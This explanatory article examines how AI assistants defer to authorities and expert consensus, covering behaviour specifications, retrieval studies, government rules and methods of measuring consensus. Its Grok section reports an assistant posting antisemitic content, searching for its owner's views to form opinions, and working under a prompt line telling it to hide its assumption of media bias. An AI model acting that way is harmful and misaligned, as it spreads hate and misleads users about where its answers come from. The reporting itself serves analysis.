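# Deference of AI assistants to authoritative sources and expert consensus

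## What it means for an AI assistant to defer

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of the questions people ask assistants are factual, and somebody has already taken a position on most of those: a health ministry, a newspaper, a fact-checking organisation or the researchers in a field. An assistant defers when, because of who makes a claim, it gives the claim more credence than its own reading of the evidence supports. Developers have to decide how much an assistant should defer across every subject at once, and critics dispute their choices.

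An obvious source on whether vitamin C prevents colds is Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Its *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (Hemilä and Chalker, 2013) pooled 29 placebo-controlled comparisons with 11,306 participants. In the general population, people who took vitamin C regularly were 0.97 times as likely to catch a cold as people who took a placebo, which is almost no difference. Among 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under extreme physical stress, the figure was 0.48. Regular use also shortened colds, by 8% in adults and 14% in children. "No" is therefore a fair short answer, but a better one includes the exception for people under extreme physical stress.

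An assistant hardly defers at all if it answers "no" after weighing those trial results, but it defers a good deal if it answers "no" because Cochrane published the review. Most real answers fall in between, since even a careful reader of the review has to trust that Hemilä and Chalker found the right trials and copied the numbers correctly.

An authoritative source is one that a developer, search engine or rating body treats as reliable on a subject because of its standing, expertise or record. Cochrane is an example. Those who treat a source as reliable can be wrong, and philosophers use a stricter term, epistemic authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Jäger's definition, on which an epistemic authority is much better placed than the person relying on it, and that person correctly believes so. A source can be one without being the other. For example, vitamin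 C became popular in the 1970s largely because the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling concluded that it would prevent and relieve colds. Anyone who deferred to Pauling's standing was wrong about prevention, at least for ordinary people.

Expert consensus is a position held by a large majority of the people qualified to judge a question. Even a good review by two authors is not a consensus, and this one covers evidence only up to November 2012.

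### Where deference enters an answer

The vitamin C answer goes through several stages before a user reads it, and any of them can introduce a preference for authority.

Deference can first arise from the training text. Official advice and paraphrases of it make up much of the web's text on common health questions, so a model can learn to give the official answer without being told to trust Cochrane. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that models are more reliable where good text is plentiful and experts strongly agree. This is an advantage when the experts are right, but it also makes it hard to separate what a model has learned about vitamin C from what it has learned about which sources people believe on the subject.

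Developers then refine the model, partly by having human raters compare answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. A rater with a few minutes per answer cannot go through 29 trials. The rater will probably look at a well-known health site and reward whichever answer matches it, in which case the model learns to match such sites too. Direct evidence on the raters' share is thin, but later training clearly can move a model's preferences among sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, compared two models built on the same base and found that they favoured markedly different sources after different further training. (One of the two had learned from another model's output, so the comparison does not isolate human ratings.)

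Developers set written policy in a behaviour specification, a published document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask that the model's confidence follow the evidence even where official bodies take another position. A company that builds a product on a model can add a system prompt, which is instructions that it places before every conversation. A pharmacy chain might tell its assistant to answer health questions only from the national health service's website, and the assistant's answer about vitamin C would then come from that website. When instructions from different parties conflict, OpenAI uses a ranking called the Chain of Command, described in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, to determine which apply.

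Many assistants also fetch documents from the web or a database and read them before answering. This step is called retrieval, and it is where researchers have measured deference most directly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 freely downloadable models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality, and the model had to pick the right one. At first neither table had a source. Then the researchers attributed one to, say, a civil registry and the other to a social media user with an invented handle, and recorded how far the model's answer moved:

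source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Both versions of the detail were equally plausible, so the shift measures deference almost exclusively. Over 7,440 such pairs, the models overall ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private persons and social media users last. This ranking may be reasonable, since a civil registry usually knows more about someone's nationality than a stranger does. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the ranking. A model that sides with a health ministry against one blog may side with the blog if several copies of its claim appear in the search results.

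Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with real names. They showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled with different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently chose by outlet, and telling them to disregard the source had little effect in a separate test on real news articles. Some preferences made sense. Models picked a paper labelled with the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its topic was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences seem to depend arbitrarily on how the name was written. One model favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name and in 53% under its X handle. All twelve models were small, so the size of the effect in today's leading assistants is uncertain, but the larger models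 in the group had stronger preferences.

Finally, deference can show in how an assistant words its answer. "Vitamin C does not prevent colds" and "experts agree that vitamin C does not prevent colds" can rest on the same single review, but the second presents that review's finding as a consensus. An assistant can also decline to pick a side. When Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third option, that the question could not be answered, most models still chose a side in most cases, although the tables gave them no grounds for it. When no source was named, the average probability of abstaining ranged from 0.2% in one model to 59% in another.

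| Point of entry | Who decides | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The people who wrote it and the developer who selected it | Nothing |
| Ratings | The raters and the developer who instructs them | Nothing |
| Behaviour specification | The developer of the model | The published document |
| System prompt | The company running the product | Usually nothing |
| Retrieval | The search engine and the model | Links to pages used, seldom to pages passed over |
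| Wording | The model | The sentence, without whatever it omits |

### Reporting, weighting and withholding

People who argue about deference often have different acts in mind. An assistant can report an authoritative body's view, give that view extra weight in reaching its own answer, or withhold competing views or give them less prominence.

An assistant can report a conclusion without believing it. The sentence "Hemilä and Chalker concluded that routine supplementation is not justified" is true because they did conclude it, and it would stay true even if a large new trial proved their review wrong. But if the assistant drops the attribution halfway through an answer, the reader can no longer tell whose conclusion it is.

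Deference in the strict sense is weighting, which means giving a claim more weight because of who makes it. Suppose an assistant finds a health agency's page denying that vitamin C prevents colds and a supplement seller's page asserting that it does, and neither page gives any data. If the assistant answers that vitamin C probably does not prevent colds, it is relying on who published each page, and most people would want it to. It is harder to say how much weight an authority should get, and philosophers disagree even on whether an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. Over-deference means following an authority when the available evidence was clearly against it, and under-deference means rejecting an authority when the available evidence supported it.

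An assistant can decide whether to withhold a claim from the user separately from how likely it thinks the claim is. It could be nearly certain that vitamin C does nothing for most people and still mention the runners and soldiers. It could also leave out a claim it considers fairly plausible because someone might be harmed by acting on it.

In practice, giving a source less weight can amount to withholding it, because an answer has room for only a few sources. If a model slightly favours one of two equally good articles at the retrieval stage and cites only that one, the other doesn't appear in the answer, even though nobody decided to suppress it.

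### What changes when an assistant does it

People can check only a small part of what they believe. Lange gives the examples of doctors, lawyers and auditors, whose conclusions people accept without understanding most of the reasons behind them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds the pocket calculator, which many people trust over their own arithmetic. Askell and Carlsmith consider such dependence healthy as long as the trust responds to how reliable the source is.

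An assistant is in much the same position. It cannot run a trial of vitamin C, and nearly everything it knows about such trials comes from other people's accounts. It also cannot safely treat all accounts alike. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A system that ignores where a page comes from risks such mistakes.

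An AI assistant differs from a human expert partly in how many people it reaches. A doctor who is wrong about vitamin C misinforms one set of patients, and other doctors may well be right. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, and people who ask it the same question tend to get similar answers. In KFF's *Poll* (2026), 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. Askell and Carlsmith give this reach as a reason for Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own views, because this could have an outsized effect on society and make opinion more uniform.

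Asking a second assistant may not help much. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong source preferences ranked sources similarly, possibly because they had learned from much the same web text. Assistants may therefore make correlated errors, which are errors that several sources share because they rely on the same data, method or earlier source. Two assistants that follow the same mistaken agency will agree, and the user may take their agreement as confirmation. Errors can also spread more slowly, through training data. Shao describes a loop in which false statements from AI systems enter the training data of later ones, and an official mistake that an assistant has repeated could presumably spread the same way.

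The other difference is that users can't easily see which source the assistant chose. A patient knows which doctor gave the advice and can often hear the doctor's hesitation. Lange points out that AI systems lack such signs of possible failure, and Shao suggests that people are less likely to directly challenge text without an identifiable author.

The user also defers to the assistant, which adds a second layer of trust to the first. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, which measures satisfaction, not accuracy. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites KFF figures showing that 56% of those who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false in its answers. An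 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that confidence. People who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

### The dispute

Describing what the two sides disagree about requires two more terms. An institutional error is a false or overconfident claim that an official, scientific or journalistic body makes or upholds. Entrenchment occurs when an error lasts longer because the systems that could expose it repeat it or hide dissent from it.

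Critics argue that assistants designed to rely on official bodies, established publishers and majority expert opinion will pass institutional errors on to millions of people as settled fact. They argue that this reliance also keeps dissent out of the answers, so people who could expose an error lose their audience and the error lasts longer.

Defenders of deference rely on what Lange calls the track-record argument, which holds that if a source is right more often than you are, you will be right more often by following it than by mixing in your own judgment. On this view, an assistant that trusted its own reading over the experts' would avoid a few institutional errors but make many new ones, and it would be easier to mislead with a plausible falsehood.

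Some critics would rely instead on crowd systems such as Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) started and Meta later adopted. Users write corrections to posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

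## Writing the instruction on whom to believe

A developer can use a behaviour specification or a system prompt to tell a model whom to believe. The specification applies to every conversation, but a change to it takes time to reach users because it guides training. A new system prompt takes effect at once, and one sentence in it can apply to every newspaper in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic have put most of their published guidance on sources in specifications. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its guidance in the system prompt of its assistant, Grok, and rewrote it several times in 2025.

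### "Reliable sources" in OpenAI's Model Spec

In its October 2025 text, OpenAI asks its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, the models should describe the significant ones and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

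OpenAI does not provide a list of reliable sources with this passage or a test for recognising one. The training text and the human raters' judgments therefore determine much of what the model treats as reliable.

The rule about attention is hard to apply when acceptance and evidence conflict. Suppose 90% of doctors accept a treatment and a large new trial finds that it doesn't work. A model could devote nine-tenths of its answer to the treatment's merits or to the trial, and either would follow half of the rule. The passage also leaves open whose acceptance counts, the public's or the researchers'. Critics who worry about entrenchment have a fair complaint, because a view that few people accept gets little space in the answers. The words "evidential support" guard against this if the model gives them priority.

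Worked examples in a specification can also teach a model a preference among sources that is not in the principles. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI marks the answer 6,109,644, from the 2022 national census, as a violation because the figure is probably out of date. The approved answer, which the model finds by searching the web in January 2025, is 6,972,807, from Worldometer, a statistics website that uses United Nations data. That figure is 14% higher, and countries seldom grow so fast in two or three years, so most of the gap probably reflects a disagreement between the census and the UN estimate. OpenAI meant the example to be about fresh data, but a model may also learn from it to prefer a website's version of a UN estimate to a national census.

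OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of an answer. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking encourages a model to hedge when it is unsure, but it does not settle how unsure the model has to be. As an illustration, suppose that confidence makes a right answer one point better and a wrong answer three points worse. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the model should drop the hedge only when

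*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3, which means *p* > 0.75

OpenAI gives no such numbers, but it asks for more caution where a mistake could do serious harm, which amounts to raising the three. Deference can affect the answer by changing *p*. If a health agency's endorsement raises *p* from 70% to 80%, the model gives the user the same answer without the "probably".

Users often build a claim into a question. Someone who asks how much vitamin C prevents a cold, for example, assumes that some amount does. Under the October 2025 text, models should already keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of August 18, 2026 also clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". A model can correct a false premise, but an unsupported one may turn out to be true, so the honest reply is that nobody has shown it yet.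 A model that treats every claim without official backing as false will wrongly correct some users whose claims are later confirmed.

Most of this guidance sets defaults. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues that side when a user asks for its view. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The company is stricter about ChatGPT, where other companies' customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions.

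### Calibrated confidence in Claude's constitution

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. They want it to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even if the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also ask it to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

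A calibrated model can be less confident than an official body that is usually right. Suppose a health agency states all of its advice as certain, and 90% of it is correct. An assistant that repeats the advice with the same certainty is overconfident, even though it chose a good source. A calibrated assistant would give the same advice in nearly every case but add "probably". Much of the disagreement with official bodies that the constitution allows may be this mild.

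The constitution also allows stronger disagreement, but it doesn't define what counts as a good reason. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to strict rules, but they grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate. All these advantages matter for deference. If a developer writes "follow the national health agency on vaccines", anyone can compare an answer with the agency's page. It is much harder to check whether Claude had good reason to disagree with the agency.

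Askell and Carlsmith trust Claude's reasoning less when Claude has to act on it. In one case they discuss, Claude finds evidence of massive fraud while working for a company. They warn that Claude may lack context, that somebody may be deceiving it, and that a series of plausible steps can lead it to a harmful conclusion. They therefore want Claude to strongly prefer conventional behaviour, arguing that acting on a wrong conclusion does more damage than discussing it. The distinction is reasonable but weaker for an assistant that gives advice, because the same flaws could lead Claude to reject a sound medical review, and the reader may then act on its answer.

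Under the constitution, Claude should still try to present several perspectives on politically sensitive topics where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so it must first judge whether a consensus exists. It also may not be vague to avoid controversy.

On most questions the two companies' texts would lead to the same answer, because the evidence usually supports what reliable sources say. When reliable sources and the evidence conflict, OpenAI's wording leaves the model to decide whether to favor "reliable sources" or "strongest scientific support", while Askell and Carlsmith favor the evidence. Both companies concede that their models do not always follow these texts.

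Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app treat some factual errors as harmful outputs to avoid, including medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus. Meta's internal rules, as Jeff Horwitz described them for Reuters in August 2025, were much looser. They allowed a chatbot to give plainly false medical information because Meta had no policy requiring accuracy.

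### Grok's instructions to distrust the media

In May 2025, xAI's system prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X described it as extremely skeptical and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The word "blindly" softens that last instruction, since few people defend blind deference, and makes it compatible with Claude's constitution.

xAI went further in July. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, quotes the new lines. For current events, subjective claims and statistics, Grok was to look for diverse sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", with "no need to repeat this to the user". A further line encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

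An editor might give a new reporter similar advice about opinion columns, but the July line lowers Grok's trust in a whole class of sources before it has read any of them, which is the opposite of deference. The clause about not repeating the line also keeps readers from learning that Grok does this.

Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that, after the change, users said its answers had moved to the right. At least one user said that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. If so, Grok was still relying on an institution for that answer.

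On July 8 Grok began posting antisemitic tropes on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI investigated with ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see what changed. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, none of which mentions experts or the media. In them, xAI had told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that its replies should be engaging and sound human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values for the sake of engagement and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

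This episode does not isolate the effect of the line about media bias, because xAI changed several instructions at about the same time and had not published all of them. Willison first suspected the lines on media bias and political incorrectness. He later noted that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The model may also have changed. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* dates the new lines to a Sunday evening, two days after Musk announced that Grok was significantly improved. Quiroz-Gutierrez's source dates them to the Monday, so it is hard to tell which early complaints concern answers from before the change.

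Grok's training probably mattered too. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. The prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, also warned about media bias and permitted politically incorrect statements, but the model's testers mainly reported a different fault. A proper test would give one model the same posts with and without the line about media bias. xAI's ablations come closest to this, and they suggest that the line wasn't the cause, but outsiders could not easily repeat them while part of the prompt was unpublished.

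Testers found that Grok 4 deferred to its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when users asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. It made similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango.

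The official prompt did not contain an instruction to consult Musk. xAI said that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, recognised itself as xAI's product and looked up what the company or Musk had said. Willison had suggested much the same. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify whom to trust instead, and in this case the model settled on the company's owner. But the problem may be limited to requests for the model's opinion. When users asked whom "one" should support, Grok 4 drew on a range of sources and compared the arguments for and against.

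Grok 4 also searched the web when users asked for its surname. It has none, and the search led it to the "MechaHitler" meme, which came from an earlier version's failure. By July 15 xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. A separate line instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

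The closest available text to Grok's current prompt is an unofficial extraction, *Grok 4.2*. It still requires independent analysis and still bars Grok from relying on Musk's beliefs for personal opinions on contentious politics. It also tells Grok to push back when it is confident of its facts and to express uncertainty when it isn't. The extracted text contains neither the May line about mainstream authority nor the July line about the media. This is weak evidence about today's Grok, since extracted prompts can be incomplete and newer models, such as the one in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), may run on other instructions. xAI has a public repository of prompts, but SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* showed in spring 2026 that the company had not updated it for six months. Musk still called Grok "maximally truth-seeking" in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

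In August 2025 Willison found that OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a hidden system prompt, even when he supplied his own. A published specification therefore doesn't always include every instruction a model receives. Willison suggested that xAI's public repository should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. The same practice would help with any developer.

### Governments that set the rule

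The US government has set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets out two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other principle requires ideological neutrality and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation on their models.

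The order relies on "reliable information" but, like OpenAI's text, doesn't settle who is reliable. This omission matters more in the order because the buyer is an official body. If a health agency buys an assistant that disagrees with the agency's website, the agency is both a party to the factual dispute and the customer who decides whether the assistant is truthful enough. The vendor would find it safer to make the model agree with the agency. The order does let vendors disclose ideological judgements through their system prompts or specifications, which gives them a commercial reason to publish both.

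China regulates what assistants may tell the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set out how to test for compliance. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. For sensitive services such as medical information, the committee's list of risks includes content that seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. That comes close to requiring the deference that xAI warned against in its May prompt.

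A rule against contradicting mainstream medicine can be right as often as mainstream medicine is, but a rule that protects a government's account of its own conduct has no such track record. OpenAI uses the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square as an example of a subject that a model must not evade. Its approved answer mentions that China heavily censors discussion of the killings, and a provider could hardly offer that answer to the public in China.

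### Choosing the wording

The writer of the instruction can tell the model to follow the authority, to weigh it against other evidence, or to judge by the evidence alone. Suppose a user asks, "Should I take vitamin C every day to make my colds shorter?" An assistant that has read the Cochrane review might answer as follows.

| Instruction | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Follow the authority | "No. A Cochrane review concluded that taking vitamin C routinely is not justified." |
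| Weigh the authority | "Probably not. Adults who took it daily had colds about 8% shorter, but the Cochrane reviewers did not think that this justified routine use." |
| Judge the evidence alone | "It helps slightly. In trials, adults who took it daily had colds about 8% shorter, or roughly half a day off a week-long cold. Whether that is worth a daily pill is up to you." |

All of these answers are accurate and rest on the same review. They differ because the review's conclusion combines a measurement with a judgement about whether half a day is worth the trouble. Cochrane is a much better authority on the measurement than on how a particular person feels about taking pills. A model that simply defers to Cochrane presents both as one finding.

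Telling the model to follow the authority still has a lot in its favour. Anyone can check the answer against the source, and a user or website with a clever argument will find it hard to talk the model out of its answer. The instruction works badly when two authorities disagree or the official page is out of date, and the model repeats every institutional error to the user.

A model told to judge the evidence alone could catch some of those errors, but it rarely has the data. It usually has summaries, news reports and sellers' pages, and somebody who wants to mislead it can invent a trial more easily than they can invent a Cochrane review. The model also can't follow the instruction literally, because it still has to trust the people who ran and reported the trials.

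Weighing the authority is closest to what a careful doctor does, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for some version of it. But neither company specifies the weights, which makes an individual answer hard to audit. The philosophical case for giving experts more or less weight matters to this choice, and so does how often the model is right when it departs from an authority, which a developer can test. If the model is right less often than the authority on some subject, the drafter should not let it depart from the authority on that subject.

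The instruction can therefore vary with the subject. For the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, a model should give the official figure, because a mistake could kill someone and the user gains little from the model's own estimate. If a user uploads trial results and asks for an analysis, the model should analyse them. For most questions in between, a drafter could write something like "Start from the most recent authoritative review. Depart from it only if you can name evidence it did not consider or a mistake it made, and tell the user when you do." Under that wording, a general suspicion of Cochrane would not be grounds for a different answer on vitamin C, but a large trial published after November 2012, when the Cochrane review's evidence ends, would be.

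## Working out what experts agree on and how much weight it deserves

An assistant that is supposed to start from expert consensus first has to find out whether one exists. On most questions, nobody has measured what experts think. Where somebody has, the result depends heavily on whom they asked, how they worded the question and how they treated people who gave no opinion.

### How the method changes the percentage

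Researchers have measured agreement on human-caused global warming more often than on almost any other scientific question. Some surveyed scientists, some rated the abstracts of papers, and some looked up who had signed public statements. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus on consensus*, compared the results, including these:

| Sample | What counted as agreement | Share agreeing |
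|---|---|---|
| 1,372 signatories of public statements about climate change | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming in the second half of the 20th century | 66% |
| The 200 of them who had published most on climate | The same | 97% |
| 3,146 Earth scientists | Human activity contributes significantly to changes in temperature | 82% |
| The 77 active climate researchers among them | The same | 97% |
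| 530 climate scientists in 30 countries, surveyed in 2003 | Climate change is mostly the result of human causes | 53% |
| 4,014 abstracts that took a position | The abstract states or implies that humans are causing warming | 97% |

Agreement is much higher among people who publish on climate: 90% to 100%, according to Cook and colleagues. They attribute the 53% figure partly to the question, which did not say which period it meant. A geologist thinking of the ice ages could reasonably have answered no.

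The paper's co-authors wrote the six studies behind the 90% to 100% range, so they were assessing their own work. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021), a later survey, supports their finding, though two of its authors also worked on the earlier paper. The survey drew 2,780 responses from geoscientists, and its team checked the publication records of those who called themselves climate experts. Of the 153 whose expertise the team confirmed, 98.7% agreed that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity.

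A survey of only published experts would overstate the agreement in a field if its journals rejected dissenters' papers. In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) searched 88,125 climate papers for words typical of earlier sceptical papers. They picked the 1,000 papers most likely to be sceptical and found 28 that were. Some dissent does get published, but very little.

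Lynas and colleagues also rated a random sample of abstracts, which shows how much depends on the treatment of silence. Of 2,718 papers about climate, 845 endorsed human causation, 4 rejected it and 1,869 took no position. The sample supports three different percentages:

- leaving out the silent papers: 845 / 849 = 99.5%
- counting silence as agreement: 2,714 / 2,718 = 99.85%
- counting silence as a failure to endorse: 845 / 2,718 = 31%

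Lynas and colleagues report the two high figures. The low one follows the approach of the economist Richard Tol, who got less than 35% from an earlier set of abstracts. Cook and colleagues reply that by Tol's rule there would be no consensus on plate tectonics either, because hardly any geologists still endorse it in print. That seems right, but counting silence as agreement can be just as misleading on a neglected question, where nearly every paper is silent because nobody has studied it.

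The wording of a question can also change the result. In one survey of climate specialists in the American Meteorological Society, 78% said humans were mostly responsible for the past 150 years of warming. The figure rises to 88% if it includes those who blamed humans and nature equally, and to 93% if it also includes those who accepted only some human contribution. An assistant that quotes any of these figures should say what the specialists agreed on.

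Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, found a larger effect. They emailed 20,085 scientists in 12 countries and asked whether they agreed with a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, but at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, only 78% did. When the team then asked scientists there whether "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, agreement rose above 99%. The Argentine scientists had apparently objected to the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", since hardly any of them doubted that a virus causes the disease.

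### Panels that grade their confidence

The number of experts who agree on a claim doesn't measure the strength of the evidence for it. Every expert in a field may agree that nobody knows the answer to a question. Assessment panels try to deal with this by reading the research together and grading each conclusion.

The best-known panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. Its authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree on it. Where they can estimate a probability, they use phrases with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "extremely likely" for at least 95%.

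Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* traces the panel's wording on warming. In 2007 the panel said human emissions were "very likely" responsible for most of it, and in 2013 "extremely likely", which halved the chance of error the wording allows from 10% to 5%. Surveys of active climate researchers show no matching rise in agreement. Those from 2009 to 2013 that Cook and colleagues list range from about 90% to 97%, and the highest figure is the earliest. In 2021 the panel called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Although the word is stronger, the claim is slightly weaker because it omits "most", a change an assistant would miss if it reported only the adjectives.

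Medical reviewers, including Cochrane's, use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients, and can raise it if the effect is very large. GRADE rates the strength of recommendations separately, so a panel can strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patient might otherwise die. An assistant is therefore wrong to infer that the evidence is strong because doctors strongly recommend a treatment.

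A graded conclusion is more useful to an assistant than the percentage of experts who agree, because the assistant can pass the grade on to the user. But panels are slow, and a fairly small group writes each chapter. Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so the final wording is partly negotiated.

### When agreement misleads

A petition shows how many people signed it, but not how many refused or never saw it. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed the Oregon Petition, which denied that greenhouse gases were causing dangerous warming. Many millions of Americans have such degrees, and the organisers listed only 39 signatories as climatologists. The same caution applies to open letters that defend a mainstream view. The 66% in the table above comes from pooling signatories on both sides, so it partly reflects how hard each side recruited.

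Scientists may also keep quiet about doubts if voicing them could lose them a grant or a job. A survey can detect those doubts where a count of papers can't, provided the respondents trust it to keep their names secret. C-SCOPE, a polling network that grew out of the COVID-19 survey and now has more than 80 institutions provisionally signed up, guarantees anonymity for this reason. Even then, the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and two-thirds of the scientists sent the original survey never replied. Agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 responses and fell to 93.2% after another 2,302, which means that only about 89% of the later respondents agreed.

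Some scientists exaggerate their agreement. Vickers and colleagues quote the American geologist Arthur Mirsky, who recalled sounding more hostile to continental drift than he was because he enjoyed needling its supporters. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. An assistant trained on the American journals of 1950 would have reported a worldwide consensus against drift that did not exist.

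Finally, many experts may be relying on the same source. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Textbooks repeated his number for three decades, and other researchers who looked through a microscope thought they saw 48 too. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better methods and counted 46. Anyone who checked ten textbooks in 1950 would have found that all ten agreed, mostly because of Painter's report.

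### How well AI tools summarise a consensus

Several companies sell tools that search the scientific literature and summarise its findings. One tool, Consensus, displays a bar called the Consensus Meter, which shows how many papers answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". The McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes a test of the tool in September 2025. When asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, Consensus produced a bar that leaned towards "yes", next to text that described the evidence in humans as insufficient.

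The meter draws on few papers, at most ten in the free mode, and apparently counts them equally regardless of quality. It can therefore count a study of mice as a "yes" to a patient's question about people. According to UBC Wiki, the tool ranks papers by citation count, recency and journal impact, none of which would exclude a mouse study. Critics of fringe treatments often write for blogs and magazines, which the tool does not search, so its count on these treatments can consist largely of papers by enthusiasts.

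The answers also varied with the wording. A question about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional treatment that applies suction to the skin, got a favourable answer, while a question about the "scientific consensus" on it got a much more sceptical one based on different papers. When the tester asked three times about the safety of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy, only one answer mentioned that the mother's illness, rather than the drug, might explain the risks that some studies report. The test was small, and the tool may have improved since. The papers it cited in the test were all real, as its makers promise.

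More recent tools can still overclaim. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools the 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. Two experts then scored the resulting texts without knowing which tool had written which. They found the texts largely accurate, but all three described agreement in the literature with more confidence than the articles justified, and NotebookLM's text claimed "absolute consensus".

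The same experiment shows why counting papers is hard to automate. Human reviewers had judged that 84 of the articles mention the plume only in passing, but the tools classified between 40% and 79% of those as substantial discussions. If a tool makes this mistake while counting support for a theory, it will count passing mentions as support. One tool also repeated an error found in several of the articles, just as the textbooks repeated the figure of 48 chromosomes. It described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the scientists who first described the plume defined it as warm, *dry* air above a moist layer.

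Tools also miss articles they can't access. In a separate search without a library login, the best tool found 42 of the 102 articles, compared with 82 when it had a login. An assistant's assessment of what experts think may therefore depend partly on which publishers' articles it can access.

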